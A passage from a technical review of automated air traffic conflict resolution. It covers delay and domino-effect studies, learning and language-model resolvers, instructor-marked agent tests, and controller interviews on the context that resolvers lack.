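| Aircraft | Manoeuvre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EWG | Fly direct to the second waypoint ahead | Valid |
| EWG | Fly direct to the third waypoint ahead | Valid |
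| EWG | Climb 1,000 feet | Conflict with AFR |
| EWG | Climb 2,000 feet | Conflict with AFR |
| EZS | Fly direct to the second waypoint ahead | Conflict with AFR |
| EZS | Fly direct to the third waypoint ahead | Conflict with AFR |
| EZS | Descend 1,000 feet | Conflict with AFR |
| EZS | Descend 2,000 feet | Conflict with EWG |
| EZS | Stop the descent early | Conflict with AFR |

The geometry explains most of these results. If EZS stopped at level 380, it would be at the same altitude as AFR, and if it continued to 370, it would be at the same altitude as EWG. A climb to level 390 would put EWG 1,000 feet above AFR, but EWG would have to pass through AFR's level, which is presumably why that climb failed too. Of the two valid solutions, the program chose the nearer waypoint because it changes the route less.

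The failure rate of seven out of nine depends on the program's list as well as on the traffic. The rules allowed EWG only climbs, because it hadn't yet flown three-quarters of its route, and allowed EZS only descents, because it was already descending. The program therefore never tested a descent by EWG to level 360. It also doesn't use changes of heading or speed, which Pérez-Castán and colleagues left for later work. A longer list might have contained more failures, more solutions or both.

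Since the conflict was only 2 minutes away, a short delay could have made a safe manoeuvre unsafe. The prototype therefore checks each manoeuvre with an immediate start, a 15-second delay and a 30-second delay. It treats a manoeuvre as free of conflicts only if all three paths are clear. The solution expires after 30 seconds, and if the conflict remains, the program calculates new solutions from the latest predictions. For this conflict, all the trials together took 1 to 2 seconds.

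The prototype tests each path against the whole sector, but it resolves only one pair at a time. If an aircraft is in conflict with two others, the program looks for a solution to each conflict separately. One of these solutions may happen to remove both conflicts, but the program doesn't search for one that does. It can therefore still run into the earlier problem of manoeuvres that are safe for one neighbour but not for all of them. If the program finds no valid manoeuvre, it alerts the controller, who has to work out a heading without its help.

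### Manoeuvres that start early or late

Cone (2010), in *Effect of Conflict Resolution Maneuver Execution Delay on Losses of Separation*, measured how often a safe manoeuvre becomes unsafe when it starts at a different time. Cone used a version of Erzberger's program called the Autoresolver and a day of Cleveland traffic from April 2007. For each conflict, Cone retested every manoeuvre that the program had found to be free of conflicts, using a different starting time.

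The program expected a crew to begin a turn 56 seconds after receiving it by data link, and a change of level after 39 seconds. These figures came from an earlier experiment with pilots. Cone tested turns that began 35 or 20 seconds earlier than expected, and 20 or 50 seconds later, which covers roughly 95% of the response times in that experiment. The results for 2,068 path stretches, leaving out conflicts between aircraft merging at an arrival fix, were:

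| Start of the turn | Primary conflict returned | Secondary conflict appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds early | 79 (3.8%) | 38 (1.8%) |
| 20 seconds early | 43 (2.1%) | 26 (1.3%) |
| 20 seconds late | 89 (4.3%) | 17 (0.8%) |
| 50 seconds late | 182 (8.8%) | 45 (2.2%) |
| At least one of the four | 252 (12.2%) | 83 (4.0%) |

This is some of the clearer evidence on causes, because each manoeuvre was safe at the expected time and only the timing changed. The bottom row counts a manoeuvre if any of the four timings produced a conflict, but a crew starts a turn only once, so the row does not give the risk for a single turn. Most crews would also start closer to the expected time than the extremes that Cone tested. The sample included manoeuvres that the program would not have chosen, so the rate for the chosen ones could be higher or lower.

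Bad timing brought back the primary conflict about three times as often as it created a secondary one. The primary conflict returned in about 5% of 15-degree turns and about 25% of 45-degree turns, and the risk rose sharply when loss of separation was 3 minutes away or less. Secondary conflicts were only slightly more common after sharper turns, and the time left made little difference. They depend more on where the other aircraft are.

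Cone also tested 534 temporary changes of level, started 20 seconds early or late. The primary conflict returned in 96 (18%) and a secondary conflict appeared in 11 (2%). Many of the 96 occurred because the aircraft returned to its original level too soon. The program had planned the climb and the return as a single manoeuvre, but a crew would receive them as two instructions, and the program had left no margin for an early return. Cone attributed this to the design of the program and the test. Apart from these cases, few changes of level led to a conflict.

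One way to reduce the risk is to include an exact starting point in the instruction, but crews then need about 2 minutes to prepare, which leaves less time for the manoeuvre and may require a sharper turn. The program could also aim for more than 5 miles of separation. An extra 1.5 miles cut the return of primary conflicts by at least half when more than 3 minutes were left, but had little effect on secondary conflicts. Reducing the risk of a returning primary conflict to nearly zero would have required more than 9 miles of separation and longer detours.

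A small margin helped much more where aircraft merged at an arrival fix. An aircraft that turns early there flies a shorter detour and reaches the fix too soon. Among solutions that kept the two aircraft 5 to 6 miles apart, the primary conflict returned in about 70% with no margin and in under 10% with an extra half mile.

The remaining option is to check a range of starting times before sending the instruction. Cone thought that this or a fixed starting point might be necessary to remove the risk of secondary conflicts. The AWARE prototype's three checks do this, but over a fairly short range. A solution expires 30 seconds after the program calculates it, and the controller has to read and accept it before then. Cone's latest turns began 106 seconds after the crew received the instruction. Those were complete route changes sent by data link, and a crew can probably carry out a simple radio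 instruction sooner. Even so, 30 seconds may be too little when the controller is busy.

### Conflicts resolved at the same time

Checking several starting times doesn't help if another aircraft changes its path in the meantime. Shortle and Belle (2013), in *A methodology for estimating the probability of potential secondary conflicts*, studied this in a system where every aircraft resolves its own conflicts. Each aircraft has the positions and plans of those nearby and picks a path clear of all of them. But this information takes time to update, so two resolutions made at almost the same moment can still conflict, as when two programs both chose level 360 in the earlier example. An aircraft may also have the wrong information about a third aircraft's planned path.

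Shortle and Belle used a simulation of traffic across the United States to count the situations in which resolving one conflict could create another. Between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 conflicts could have led to a clash between simultaneous resolutions, which fits the earlier result of 11 in 6,000, or about 0.2%, from Consiglio and colleagues (2007). About 1 in 10 resolutions could have caused a conflict with a third aircraft.

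These are rates of candidates for secondary conflicts. To get the rate of actual conflicts, one would have to multiply by the chance that a candidate becomes a conflict, which Shortle and Belle say might be very small. For a third aircraft, this has to include the chance that its stated plan is wrong. If that happened 1 time in 100, at most about 1 resolution in 1,000 would lead to a conflict of this kind. The estimates are rough and sensitive to the assumptions. The figure of 1 in 10 is best read as a measure of how often a resolver depends on correct information about a third aircraft.

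### The domino effect parameter

The studies so far examine manoeuvres individually. To measure the effect on a whole airspace, researchers at Delft University of Technology run the same traffic with and without resolution. Sunil, Maas and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship Between Traffic Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Airspace*, define the domino effect parameter as

(conflicts added − conflicts removed) / conflicts without resolution

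which is the same as

(conflicts with resolution / conflicts without resolution) − 1

They credit the measure to two papers from 2000, one by Krozel and colleagues and the other by Bilimoria and colleagues.

Suppose a simulation has 100 conflicts with the resolver off. With it on, 40 of them never arise, because at least one of the aircraft has already moved elsewhere, but 70 new ones appear. The total is 130, so the parameter is (70 − 40) / 100 = 0.3, a 30% increase in conflicts.

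A conflict counts as soon as the program detects it, even if the aircraft then avoid each other. A perfect resolver with no side effects would still detect all 100 conflicts and score 0, not −1. The parameter therefore does not directly measure how many conflicts end in a loss of separation.

A negative value means that resolution reduced the total number of conflicts, though some manoeuvres may still have created new ones. If resolution prevented 60 of 100 original conflicts but created 40 new ones, the parameter would be −0.2. Two resolvers with equal scores may therefore have created very different numbers of conflicts.

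The measure exists only in simulation, since no one can run real traffic without resolving its conflicts.

### How density changes the result

The Delft studies mostly use Modified Voltage Potential, the resolver behind the chain model in the previous section. It makes aircraft repel each other a little like electric charges. It predicts where two aircraft will be closest, calculates how far short of the minimum separation they will be, and adds enough sideways speed to make up the shortfall before they get there. If the minimum is 5 miles and two aircraft are due to pass 3 miles apart in 5 minutes, they need 2 more miles, so each adds 24 knots directed away from the other. When an aircraft is in conflict with several others, the resolver calculates the change for each pair and adds up the results.

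Sunil and colleagues, in their 2017 study, ran this resolver in a square of airspace 500 miles across with ten densities of traffic, from 1 to 40 aircraft per 10,000 square miles. With ten versions of each density, three combinations of look-ahead time and separation, and the resolver on or off, this came to 600 runs. Their model predicts that

domino effect parameter = density / (capacity − density)

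This is the k / (1 − k) of the chain model, with k, the number of new conflicts per resolution, equal to density divided by capacity. They calculate the capacity as

(V × T + L) × (2T − t) / (2 × e × D × V × T²)

Here V is the speed (550 knots), T the period of measurement (1 hour), L the average length of a flight (435.5 miles), t the look-ahead time, D the required separation, and e the extra distance that the program searches after each conflict. They published the simulated values only as graphs, but the formula gives these increases in the number of conflicts:

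| Setting | 10 aircraft per 10,000 square miles | 20 aircraft | 40 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 miles of separation, 5-minute look-ahead | 7% | 16% | 37% |
| 2.5 miles of separation, 2.5-minute look-ahead | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| 5 miles of separation, 5-minute look-ahead | 16% | 38% | 124% |

The model's capacity estimates for the first two rows were close to those from the simulations. Its estimate for the last row was much too pessimistic, for the reasons given in the previous section.

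Applying these percentages to other airspace would be a mistake, because the measurement period alone makes a large difference. As the measurement period T becomes very long, the capacity in the formula approaches 1 / (D × e). For the first row this is 86 aircraft per 10,000 square miles, compared with 147 for a one-hour measurement, and the increase at the highest density would be 88% instead of 37%. The pattern seems more reliable, with the effect small in light traffic and growing faster and faster as the airspace fills up.

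### When resolution reduces conflicts

This model can't produce a negative value because it assumes that resolution doesn't change the rate of conflicts per mile. Yet Sunil and colleagues had already reported negative values from two sets of simulations in 2016. In one, the parameter was negative and kept falling as traffic density increased within a fairly low range. In the other, it rose from negative to positive at very high densities.

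Their explanation is that the resolver spreads aircraft out. Since aircraft push each other away from crowded areas, any two of them are less likely to meet. To allow for this, they split the parameter into three parts:

domino effect parameter = (safety × efficiency × 1 / (1 − k)) − 1

Safety is the chance of a conflict between two aircraft with resolution, divided by the chance without it. Efficiency is the total flying time with resolution, divided by the total without it. The last part is the chain reaction described in the previous section.

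Suppose spreading out reduces the chance of a conflict by 20%, detours add 2% to flying time, and k is 0.1. The change in conflicts is 0.8 × 1.02 / 0.9 − 1, or about −0.09, so there are 9% fewer conflicts even though one resolution in ten causes a new one. If k rises to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the same formula gives 36% more conflicts. This fits the pattern in the simulations, but Sunil and colleagues hadn't yet worked out how each part depends on density, and they offered the spreading effect as a hypothesis.

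### How the method changes the result

*iFly in BlueSky* (Van Baardwijk, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, compares Modified Voltage Potential with A3, a resolver that generates and checks paths in a similar way to Erzberger's program. In A3, aircraft broadcast their planned routes as well as their present position and speed. A3 detects conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead, and the aircraft with lower priority has to give way. A3 tries turns of up to 60 degrees, in steps of 1 degree, until it finds a route that avoids conflicts for 15 minutes. For conflicts less than 3 minutes away, it uses a simpler change of heading, and both aircraft have to act.

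At 35, 40 and 45 aircraft per 10,000 square miles, A3 had a markedly lower domino effect parameter, fewer conflicts and fewer losses of separation. For comparison, the thesis gives 32 as the maximum density over the Netherlands in 2017. A3's results fit the earlier point that a longer look-ahead helps a resolver that tests paths before choosing them.

The safety results were less one-sided. When aircraft lost separation, they came closer together under A3 than under Modified Voltage Potential. Some came within two-thirds of the required distance, which never happened with Modified Voltage Potential. Van Baardwijk suspects the cause is a difference between this version of A3 and the original, for which an earlier safety study had found no such close encounters. One known difference is an unintended 10-second delay before every short-range resolution. Still, the domino effect parameter alone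 is not enough to judge a resolver, since a method can cause fewer conflicts and handle the remaining ones worse.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing other aircraft's plans, because the two methods differ in many other ways. Modified Voltage Potential can change speed, and it often slowed aircraft down, which kept them in the area longer and raised the density above the intended level. Under A3 the density fell below that level, possibly because low-priority aircraft made long detours around the busy area. A3 also had to wait for simulated pilots to approve its manoeuvres, while Modified Voltage Potential acted at once. Van Baardwijk ran each scenario only once per method, so there is no estimate of how much the results vary by chance.

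### What simulated traffic leaves out

The two Delft studies with detailed results keep all aircraft at one level. In Erzberger's simulation, only 30% to 36% of conflicts were between two aircraft in steady cruise, so the Delft figures leave out the kinds of encounter that produced most of the conflicts over Cleveland. In another study, Sunil looked at airspace where each level is reserved for a narrow range of headings and found that climbing and descending aircraft caused most of the conflicts. A resolver has more directions to choose from in three dimensions, but it also has to predict climb rates, which vary with weight and weather. Cone's test did not include errors in climb rate, which Cone warned could make the primary conflict significantly more likely to return.

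The simulations leave out other errors too. Sunil and colleagues gave every aircraft perfect knowledge of the others' positions and speeds, and van Baardwijk left out wind. Cone's results with timing errors show that even small departures from a planned path can bring conflicts back, so including these errors would probably make most resolvers look worse. Some other omissions make resolvers look worse than they would in real traffic, where flow managers would have prevented some of Erzberger's unresolved arrival conflicts. Erzberger also wanted the program to work with tools for avoiding severe weather, recovering from faults and handling aircraft without the right equipment before it entered service.

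The 2017 Delft simulations didn't count or resolve a conflict if its closest point of approach lay outside the simulated area. A manoeuvre that moved a conflict across the boundary would therefore have counted as an improvement, even though real airspace continues on the other side, usually under another controller.

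## Tests of learning and planning agents

Engineers wrote the rules for all the resolvers in the simulations above, whereas a learning agent works out its own rule by practice. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the agent controls an aircraft in a simulator, receives a score after each step, and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to higher total scores. Its designers choose what it observes, what it can do, and what adds or subtracts points.

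*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical set-up. The agent flies one aircraft through a square of airspace 400 kilometres across, with three flight levels. Every 30 seconds it observes its own position, speed and heading, its destination's position, and the three nearest aircraft. It has 27 possible actions, each combining a choice of heading (turn 5 degrees either way or hold), speed (change by 50 knots either way or hold) and flight level (move up or down one or stay). It earns 1 point for reaching the destination. It loses 0.001 for every step, 0.5 for a loss of separation (here, less than 10 kilometres from an aircraft at the same level), and 1 for a near collision (less than 200 metres), which also ends the flight.

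### What the reward favours

Take aircraft A, B and C from the earlier worked example, and suppose that another aircraft occupies level 360. A can avoid B by climbing, which brings it too close to C at minute 6, or by making a safe turn that adds 2 minutes. A reaches its destination in 20 steps with the climb and 24 with the turn. The scores under two possible rewards are:

| Reward | Climb | Turn |
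|---|---|---|
| 1 point for clearing the conflict with B and arriving, minus 0.001 per step | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| The same, minus 0.5 for every loss of separation | 0.480 | 0.976 |

With the first reward, the climb scores highest by 0.004 points, so more training would only make the agent choose it more reliably. The penalty in the second reward reverses the choice.

However, a penalty puts a price on a loss of separation and doesn't forbid it. If the climb led to a loss only some of the time, it would still score better on average whenever the chance was below 0.004 / 0.5, or 0.8%. Li and colleagues also discount future points by 1% per step, a common practice that makes late arrival more costly. With that discount, the threshold rises to about 8%. An agent trained on these numbers would accept up to an 8% chance of losing separation to save 2 minutes. (This leaves out another term in their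 reward, a penalty for distance from the destination, which would push the agent further towards speed.)

Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) set much heavier penalties in an earlier system, described in *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts*. It deducts 5 points for each loss of separation and 10 for each alert, meaning a conflict only seconds away. Most penalties for leaving the flight plan are roughly a point or less.

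### What the agent can't observe

Even a very heavy penalty can't teach A to avoid C if A's observations don't include C. The agent then can't tell whether C is at level 380 or the level is empty, so it has to choose the same manoeuvre in both cases. With the undiscounted scores, if C is there less than 0.8% of the time, the agent will always climb and will occasionally lose separation. If C is there more often, the agent will always turn, even when the climb would have been safe. Changing the reward only replaces one mistake with the other, so the agent needs to observe C to get both cases right.

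Both systems have gaps of this kind. Li and colleagues' agent observes the 3 currently nearest of about 36 other aircraft. C starts 100 nautical miles from A but closes at 16 miles a minute, so three aircraft flying alongside A could keep the agent from observing C until quite late.

In Vouros and colleagues' system, each flight observes only the flights already in conflict with it. C isn't in conflict with A until A climbs, so A's observations wouldn't include C when A makes its decision. Their neural network passes some information between neighbours, so A could indirectly receive information about an aircraft in conflict with B, but not about one with no conflicts. The reward covers all losses of separation, but the agent lacks some of the information it would need to prevent them.

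### The diffusion-based resolver

Li and colleagues wanted an agent that keeps several good manoeuvres available for the same conflict. Their program starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a probability for each of the 27 actions, a technique borrowed from image generators. More conventional methods, such as the widely used PPO, tend to settle on one manoeuvre, which may be blocked.

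The agent trained in progressively heavier traffic, from 3 other aircraft up to 36, and was then tested on 1,000 flights at each of three densities. The table compares it with PPO and with Safe-DQN-X, a method that scores safety separately from progress.

| Other aircraft | Result | Diffusion | PPO | Safe-DQN-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Lost separation | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 24 | Near collision | 0% | 0% | 0% |
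| 36 | Lost separation | 0.7% | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| 36 | Near collision | 0.3% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 48 | Lost separation | 2.8% | 10.7% | 7.2% |
| 48 | Near collision | 1.2% | 6.4% | 3.0% |

The success rates show little of this difference. With 48 other aircraft, the diffusion agent succeeded on 94.1% of flights and PPO on 93.3%, although PPO lost separation almost four times as often. A flight counts as a success if it reaches its destination without a near collision, even if it loses separation on the way. Only 6.7% of PPO's flights ended in a near collision or a timeout, so at least 4% of its flights must have lost separation and still counted as successes. PPO also finished training with a slightly higher reward than the diffusion agent.

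The range of manoeuvres seems to matter. When Li and colleagues replaced the diffusion part with a simpler one that favours a single manoeuvre, losses of separation at the highest density rose from 2.8% to 12.3%.

New conflicts weren't counted separately. A comparison run without manoeuvres would have been fairly easy, because the other aircraft fly straight at constant speed and never react. Because they never react, the test also couldn't produce a chain reaction among several resolvers.

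A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues came closer to measuring how often an agent moves into another aircraft's path. They built three encounters in which aircraft on neighbouring levels blocked some obvious manoeuvres. In one, an early descent would cause a loss of separation. They sampled the agent's first action many times and simulated what followed, counting any loss of separation, near collision or timeout as a failure. The failure rate would have been a reasonable estimate of how often the agent moved into another aircraft's path, but they published maps of only the successful first actions and described the success rate as high without giving a figure.

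### Layered safety

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, combined learning with the kind of pairwise safety filter discussed in the theory section. Each aircraft identifies its most urgent neighbour, and the filter changes the learned action as little as possible to keep the aircraft safe from that neighbour. They show that three air taxis can start in positions that are safe for every pair and still come too close, even with all their filters working.

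The learned layer is meant to keep aircraft out of such positions. Training penalises an aircraft when more than one neighbour is within a set range and at least one of them is approaching. A single close neighbour brings no penalty, because the filter can handle it. Penalising an aircraft for being near any other is less targeted and can make agents too cautious to reach their destinations.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on simulated air taxi routes around San Francisco Bay, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. They ran 25 simulations for each version of the training. The percentages give the share of recorded moments when aircraft were too close, not the share of flights.

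| Training | Merging routes: too close | Merging routes: travel time | Crossing routes: too close | Crossing routes: travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 0.055% | 676 s | 0.058% | 987 s |
| Filter only | 0.042% | 618 s | 0.129% | 781 s |
| Filter and penalty | 0.021% | 451 s | 0.056% | 661 s |

The full method was the fastest on both layouts and clearly the safest where routes merged. Where routes crossed, it was barely safer than training with no safety measures, and training with the filter alone more than doubled the time aircraft spent too close together. Small differences may be due to chance, since the air taxi results don't include margins of error.

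The study also reports a "conflict" rate, but this is the share of time with several neighbours in range, not the number of conflicts the manoeuvres caused. The mathematical guarantee covers one aircraft and its neighbours, but not whether the neighbours' own manoeuvres interfere with each other. The method works only in the horizontal plane.

### Denser and unfamiliar traffic

Learning agents often do worse in traffic unlike the traffic they trained in. The diffusion agent, which trained with up to 36 other aircraft, lost separation four times as often with 48. Choi and colleagues found a larger drop in performance for DG-PPO, a rival method that learns its own safety rule. After training with four small drones, its drones were too close together 0.04% of the time in a test with four, and 9.1% of the time in a test with eight in a new layout. With the layered method, drones were never too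 close together in either test.

Vouros and colleagues had found a similar problem with real flight data from a sector near Barcelona. A model trained on 30 traffic scenarios together resolved 96% of the conflicts in those scenarios but only 37.5% in six new ones. A second model, trained on 36 scenarios in batches of six, resolved 81% in training and 90% in the new scenarios. The second model also had about three times as many practice runs, so training in batches may not be the only reason for the improvement.

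These percentages are a poor guide to secondary conflicts. A third model scored 66.67% on the same six scenarios. The three test scores could be percentages of the same number of conflicts only if there were at least 120, yet the best model made about 15 manoeuvres in all. More likely, each model's manoeuvres added or removed conflicts, so the totals differed. Vouros and colleagues don't give the totals, and they show losses of separation and alerts only as curves from training. Yet their software calculates the additional conflicts that a manoeuvre may cause, to display them to the controller.

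Learning seems to reduce losses of separation without eliminating them, and much of the improvement can disappear in denser or unfamiliar traffic. None of the three studies measured whether learning reduces the number of conflicts that resolvers cause.

### Language models as resolvers

Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, trained a language model to control the speed of small delivery drones. At each step, the model receives a written description of its own drone and the two closest ones ahead, and outputs "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate". It therefore has no information about the drone behind when it slows down for one ahead.

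The model was trained on more than 38,000 decisions made by a hand-written rule. After training, it chose the same action as the rule in 88% of new cases, up from 27%. Sharifi and colleagues then had it fly 10 drones alongside 15 to 20 that followed the rule. In three traffic layouts, 77%, 62% and 52% of the model's drones finished without a near collision, compared with 5% to 20% for the untrained model. These rates are still well below the 88% agreement on individual decisions. A flight involves many steps, and one wrong speed changes the situation at the next step.

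They also tried reinforcement learning, which did worse on both tests. The reward depended on whether the model's action matched the rule's and on the format of its answer, so near collisions during a flight never affected the score. The study counts near collisions between two of the model's drones separately from those with a rule-following drone, but it doesn't identify secondary conflicts. It also doesn't report how the rule would have done flying all the drones, so it is hard to tell whether the failures came from the model copying the rule poorly or from the rule itself. The model, Qwen-Math-7B, is small and dates from 2024, so stronger current models might do considerably better.

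*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in extended radio exchanges. Giving the models an example transcript made eight of them sound more like a human controller, but didn't improve the ratings of their decisions. Replacing the models' own earlier messages with the real ones improved all nine, which suggests their mistakes were building up over the conversation. These scores measure wording and judged quality, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of secondary conflicts either.

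### Agent Mallard: propose, simulate, revise

Agent Mallard, the planning program from the theory section, uses manoeuvres taken from controllers' practice rather than learned from rewards. Kent and colleagues designed it for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so aircraft in the two lanes follow tracks 7 miles apart. The navigation standard keeps each aircraft within 1 mile of its track, which leaves at least 5 miles between them.

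Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same level. Mallard would deal with them as follows:

1. It classifies the conflict by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative direction and relative speed. There are 36 types, and for this one the first choice is for both aircraft to move to the lane on their own left, or both to their own right, which puts them in opposite lanes.
2. It changes only the part of each plan that led to the conflict. A descent planned for later stays in place.
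3. It repeats the whole-sector simulation, varying the wind, the aircraft's performance and the pilots' response times.
4. If one of the aircraft now comes too close to a third and Mallard can't resolve that as well, the next choice is a descent by one aircraft.

The plans also use conditions instead of fixed times. For example, an aircraft returns to its route once the two aircraft have passed each other, not at 14:23. This should reduce the timing problem that Cone measured, because a late first turn also delays the return. Conditions can't make up for a first turn that comes too late to avoid the other aircraft, so the simulation still has to test slow responses.

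Most of Mallard was still a design. Kent and colleagues had built the plan structure, the link to the simulator, the detection and classification of conflicts, and manoeuvres for common types. They mention choosing the search limit during testing, so they had presumably run some version of the search. They walked through the design with UK controllers and instructors, who found the reasoning broadly familiar, and ran early tests on a few training exercises with isolated conflicts. In those tests Mallard could find solutions that caused no secondary conflict, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs, a success rate or a comparison with another resolver. They used the same simulator to check the plans and evaluate the results, so an error in its model of the aircraft could have gone unnoticed in both. They had yet to test Mallard in realistic traffic flows with several conflicts at once,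 or to run experiments on whether controllers can use the displays.

*Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) describes a planner with the narrower task of finding a landing path for an aircraft in an emergency. In a benchmark based on recorded traffic, it avoided conflicts with other aircraft in 60% of cases, compared with 50.4% for a standard geometric method. In some cases, no path could have avoided a conflict because another aircraft was in the only available corridor when the landing aircraft needed it.

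### Tests marked by instructors

Mallard belongs to Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's tests of two other agents, Hawk and Falcon, on exercises from the NATS course for new controllers. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes by optimisation. Neither is a learning agent. Each controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises in January 2025 while instructors marked it on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. Hawk took the tests again in August 2025 after its developers revised it.

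In the first round, the instructors noted that Hawk made short-term plans for conflicts but didn't always consider the bigger picture. Its developers changed it to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August it passed on planning, controlling and coordination. Falcon had passed only on coordination.

Both agents failed on safety in every round, even though the assessors' comments record no losses of separation. The course requires controllers to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the wind changed, a pilot responded late or no further instruction followed. The assessors found six cases in which Hawk hadn't done this, as well as one unsafe instruction. None of these seven problems would have appeared in a count of losses of separation. The marks don't show how many of them arose from resolving another conflict,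 although it might be possible to tell from the written reports.

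## Interviews and working trials: the context that resolvers lack

Controllers in a working sector rely on agreements with neighbouring units, local habits and plans that they may not have entered in any computer. A resolver that lacks this information can create a new conflict between aircraft, keep all aircraft separated but break another constraint such as an agreed handover level, or give a controller more work without breaking any rule. Only a new conflict between aircraft counts as a secondary conflict, though extra work may contribute to one later by taking the controller's attention away from other traffic.

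### The Malmö trial

In November 2025, Pérez-Castán and colleagues tried out the AWARE prototype with controllers at the area control centre in Malmö, Sweden. When the program predicted a conflict, a colour-coded window next to the aircraft's labels showed the highest-ranked manoeuvre. The controller could accept it with a left click or cancel it with a right click.

The researchers then interviewed nine controllers from several air navigation service providers, individually and in groups. The controllers worked en route or near airports, in airspace with fixed routes or in free-route airspace, where aircraft can fly directly between distant points. The table lists the main mismatches between their practice and the prototype as they perceived it. The last column applies the earlier distinction between context and preferences.

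| Subject | Controllers' practice | Prototype | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Follow written and unwritten rules on minima, levels and handovers | Applies only the formal separation rules | Context |
| Free-route airspace | Rely heavily on headings | Favours direct routes | Context |
| Speed | Apply speed limits and local procedures | Doesn't fully allow for them | Context |
| Predictions | Correct them using radar speeds and climb rates | Needs better weather and operational data | Context |
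| Close crossings | Avoid some that are above the minimum | May propose one at 7 miles | Some of both |
| Changes of level | Usually turn aircraft or change speed first | Sometimes favours a change of level | Some of both |
| Choice of solutions | Prepare several and pick one | Offers a single "optimal" solution | Preferences |

Nine interviews are enough to show that a gap exists. If even one controller describes a real rule that the program lacks, the program could break it. But the interviews can't show how often this would happen. Pérez-Castán and colleagues don't report how many manoeuvres the controllers accepted in the trial, or whether any would have caused a conflict.

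### Problems for the next sector

Separation minima can change at a sector boundary. The controllers gave the example of a sector that requires 10 miles next to others that require 3, 5, 8 or 20. Suppose a resolver leaves two aircraft 6 miles apart, one behind the other at the same level and speed, in a sector with a 5-mile minimum. If the next sector requires 10 miles, they will be too close as soon as they enter it, and the receiving controller will have to widen the gap by 4 miles. Slowing the second aircraft by 30 knots would take 8 minutes, during which it would fly about 60 miles. The prototype would flag the pair for attention, as it does any two aircraft predicted to come within 10 miles and 1,000 feet of each other. But it calculates solutions only for conflicts, which it defines using a 5-mile minimum, so it wouldn't propose a way to widen the gap before the handover.

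Unwritten arrangements are harder to program than written ones. For handovers in some terminal areas (the busy airspace around airports), controllers prefer to separate aircraft vertically rather than horizontally, though no letter of agreement requires it. A resolver that separates two arrivals horizontally follows the written rules but may leave the next controller to rearrange them.

Both of the prototype's valid solutions for EWG raise a similar difficulty because they sent the aircraft directly to a point in the next sector. In free-route airspace, the controllers often use headings to avoid sending an aircraft to a different control centre from the one in its flight plan. They also said that conflict detection tools typically leave out conflicts beyond the sector boundary, so controllers rely on experience and coordination with neighbours to anticipate them.

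Controllers sometimes pass problems on too. In August 2012, NASA simulated five sectors near Cleveland under four conditions, each with more traffic and automation than the last. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, reports on the third condition, which had about 50% more traffic than usual. Five controllers could ask a resolver based on Erzberger's work for solutions and accept, change or reject them. They rejected 45% of its solutions when the loss of separation was expected inside their own sector and 67% when it was expected outside. In some of the latter cases, they left the conflict alone until they had handed the aircraft over. That may be reasonable if the next controller knows the traffic there better, but it leaves less time to act.

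One of the 15 losses of separation in that condition involved such a boundary. A departing aircraft climbed into another's path. When the alert appeared, a controller in an adjacent sector was responsible for one of the two aircraft. That controller requested a solution from the resolver three times, but it found none within its limits. The controller of the sector where the loss was predicted didn't use the resolver. Homola and colleagues conclude that the resolver can't reasonably be blamed, and the failure seems to owe at least as much to the division of responsibility as to the resolver.

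In *Aircraft Deconfliction Responsibility*, Cabrall tested a possible remedy, a procedure that lets responsibility for a conflict extend across sector boundaries. Participants preferred it to a procedure more like today's, and with it they needed less spoken coordination and resolved conflicts faster. Other measures of aircraft performance did not differ significantly between the two procedures.

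A solution can also move a problem from the air to the ground. In *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution*, Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues (2021) describe how arrivals on a new satellite-guided approach to Gillespie Field, near San Diego, fly head-on towards aircraft departing to the northwest. The departures can't turn west until they reach a minimum height, and the military controls the airspace there. Controllers therefore hold them on the ground for about 20 minutes, which they didn't have to do before the new approach. No aircraft come too close, so the delay wouldn't show up in a count of conflicts. Surakitbanharn and colleagues suggest that leaving more space between arrivals might reduce the total delay, because departures could use the gaps.

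The account comes from a single senior controller at the Southern California approach control centre, whom the researchers met three times in February 2014. They say they aren't trying to draw general conclusions, but the case still illustrates a drawback that a resolver scored only on separation would ignore.

### Winds, climb rates and speeds

A program can mispredict an aircraft's path because of the weather or the aircraft's climb rate or speed. The controllers interviewed for AWARE said that programs often rely on infrequent weather updates, so they check predictions against the speeds and climb rates they see on radar. They also apply speed limits that a program may not include, such as 250 knots in terminal areas. If a program predicts that an aircraft will fly at 280 knots there, its predicted position will be wrong by half a mile after one minute and by 5 miles after ten, which is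 enough to hide a conflict or make a safe manoeuvre unsafe.

The Southern California controller also knew which airlines tended to fly fast near the airport, and left room for that. Instructions don't always solve the problem, because some aircraft don't or can't follow them. If an aircraft slows down too early on its final approach, the controller may have to take the one behind out of the queue, although its crew did nothing wrong, and find it a new gap.

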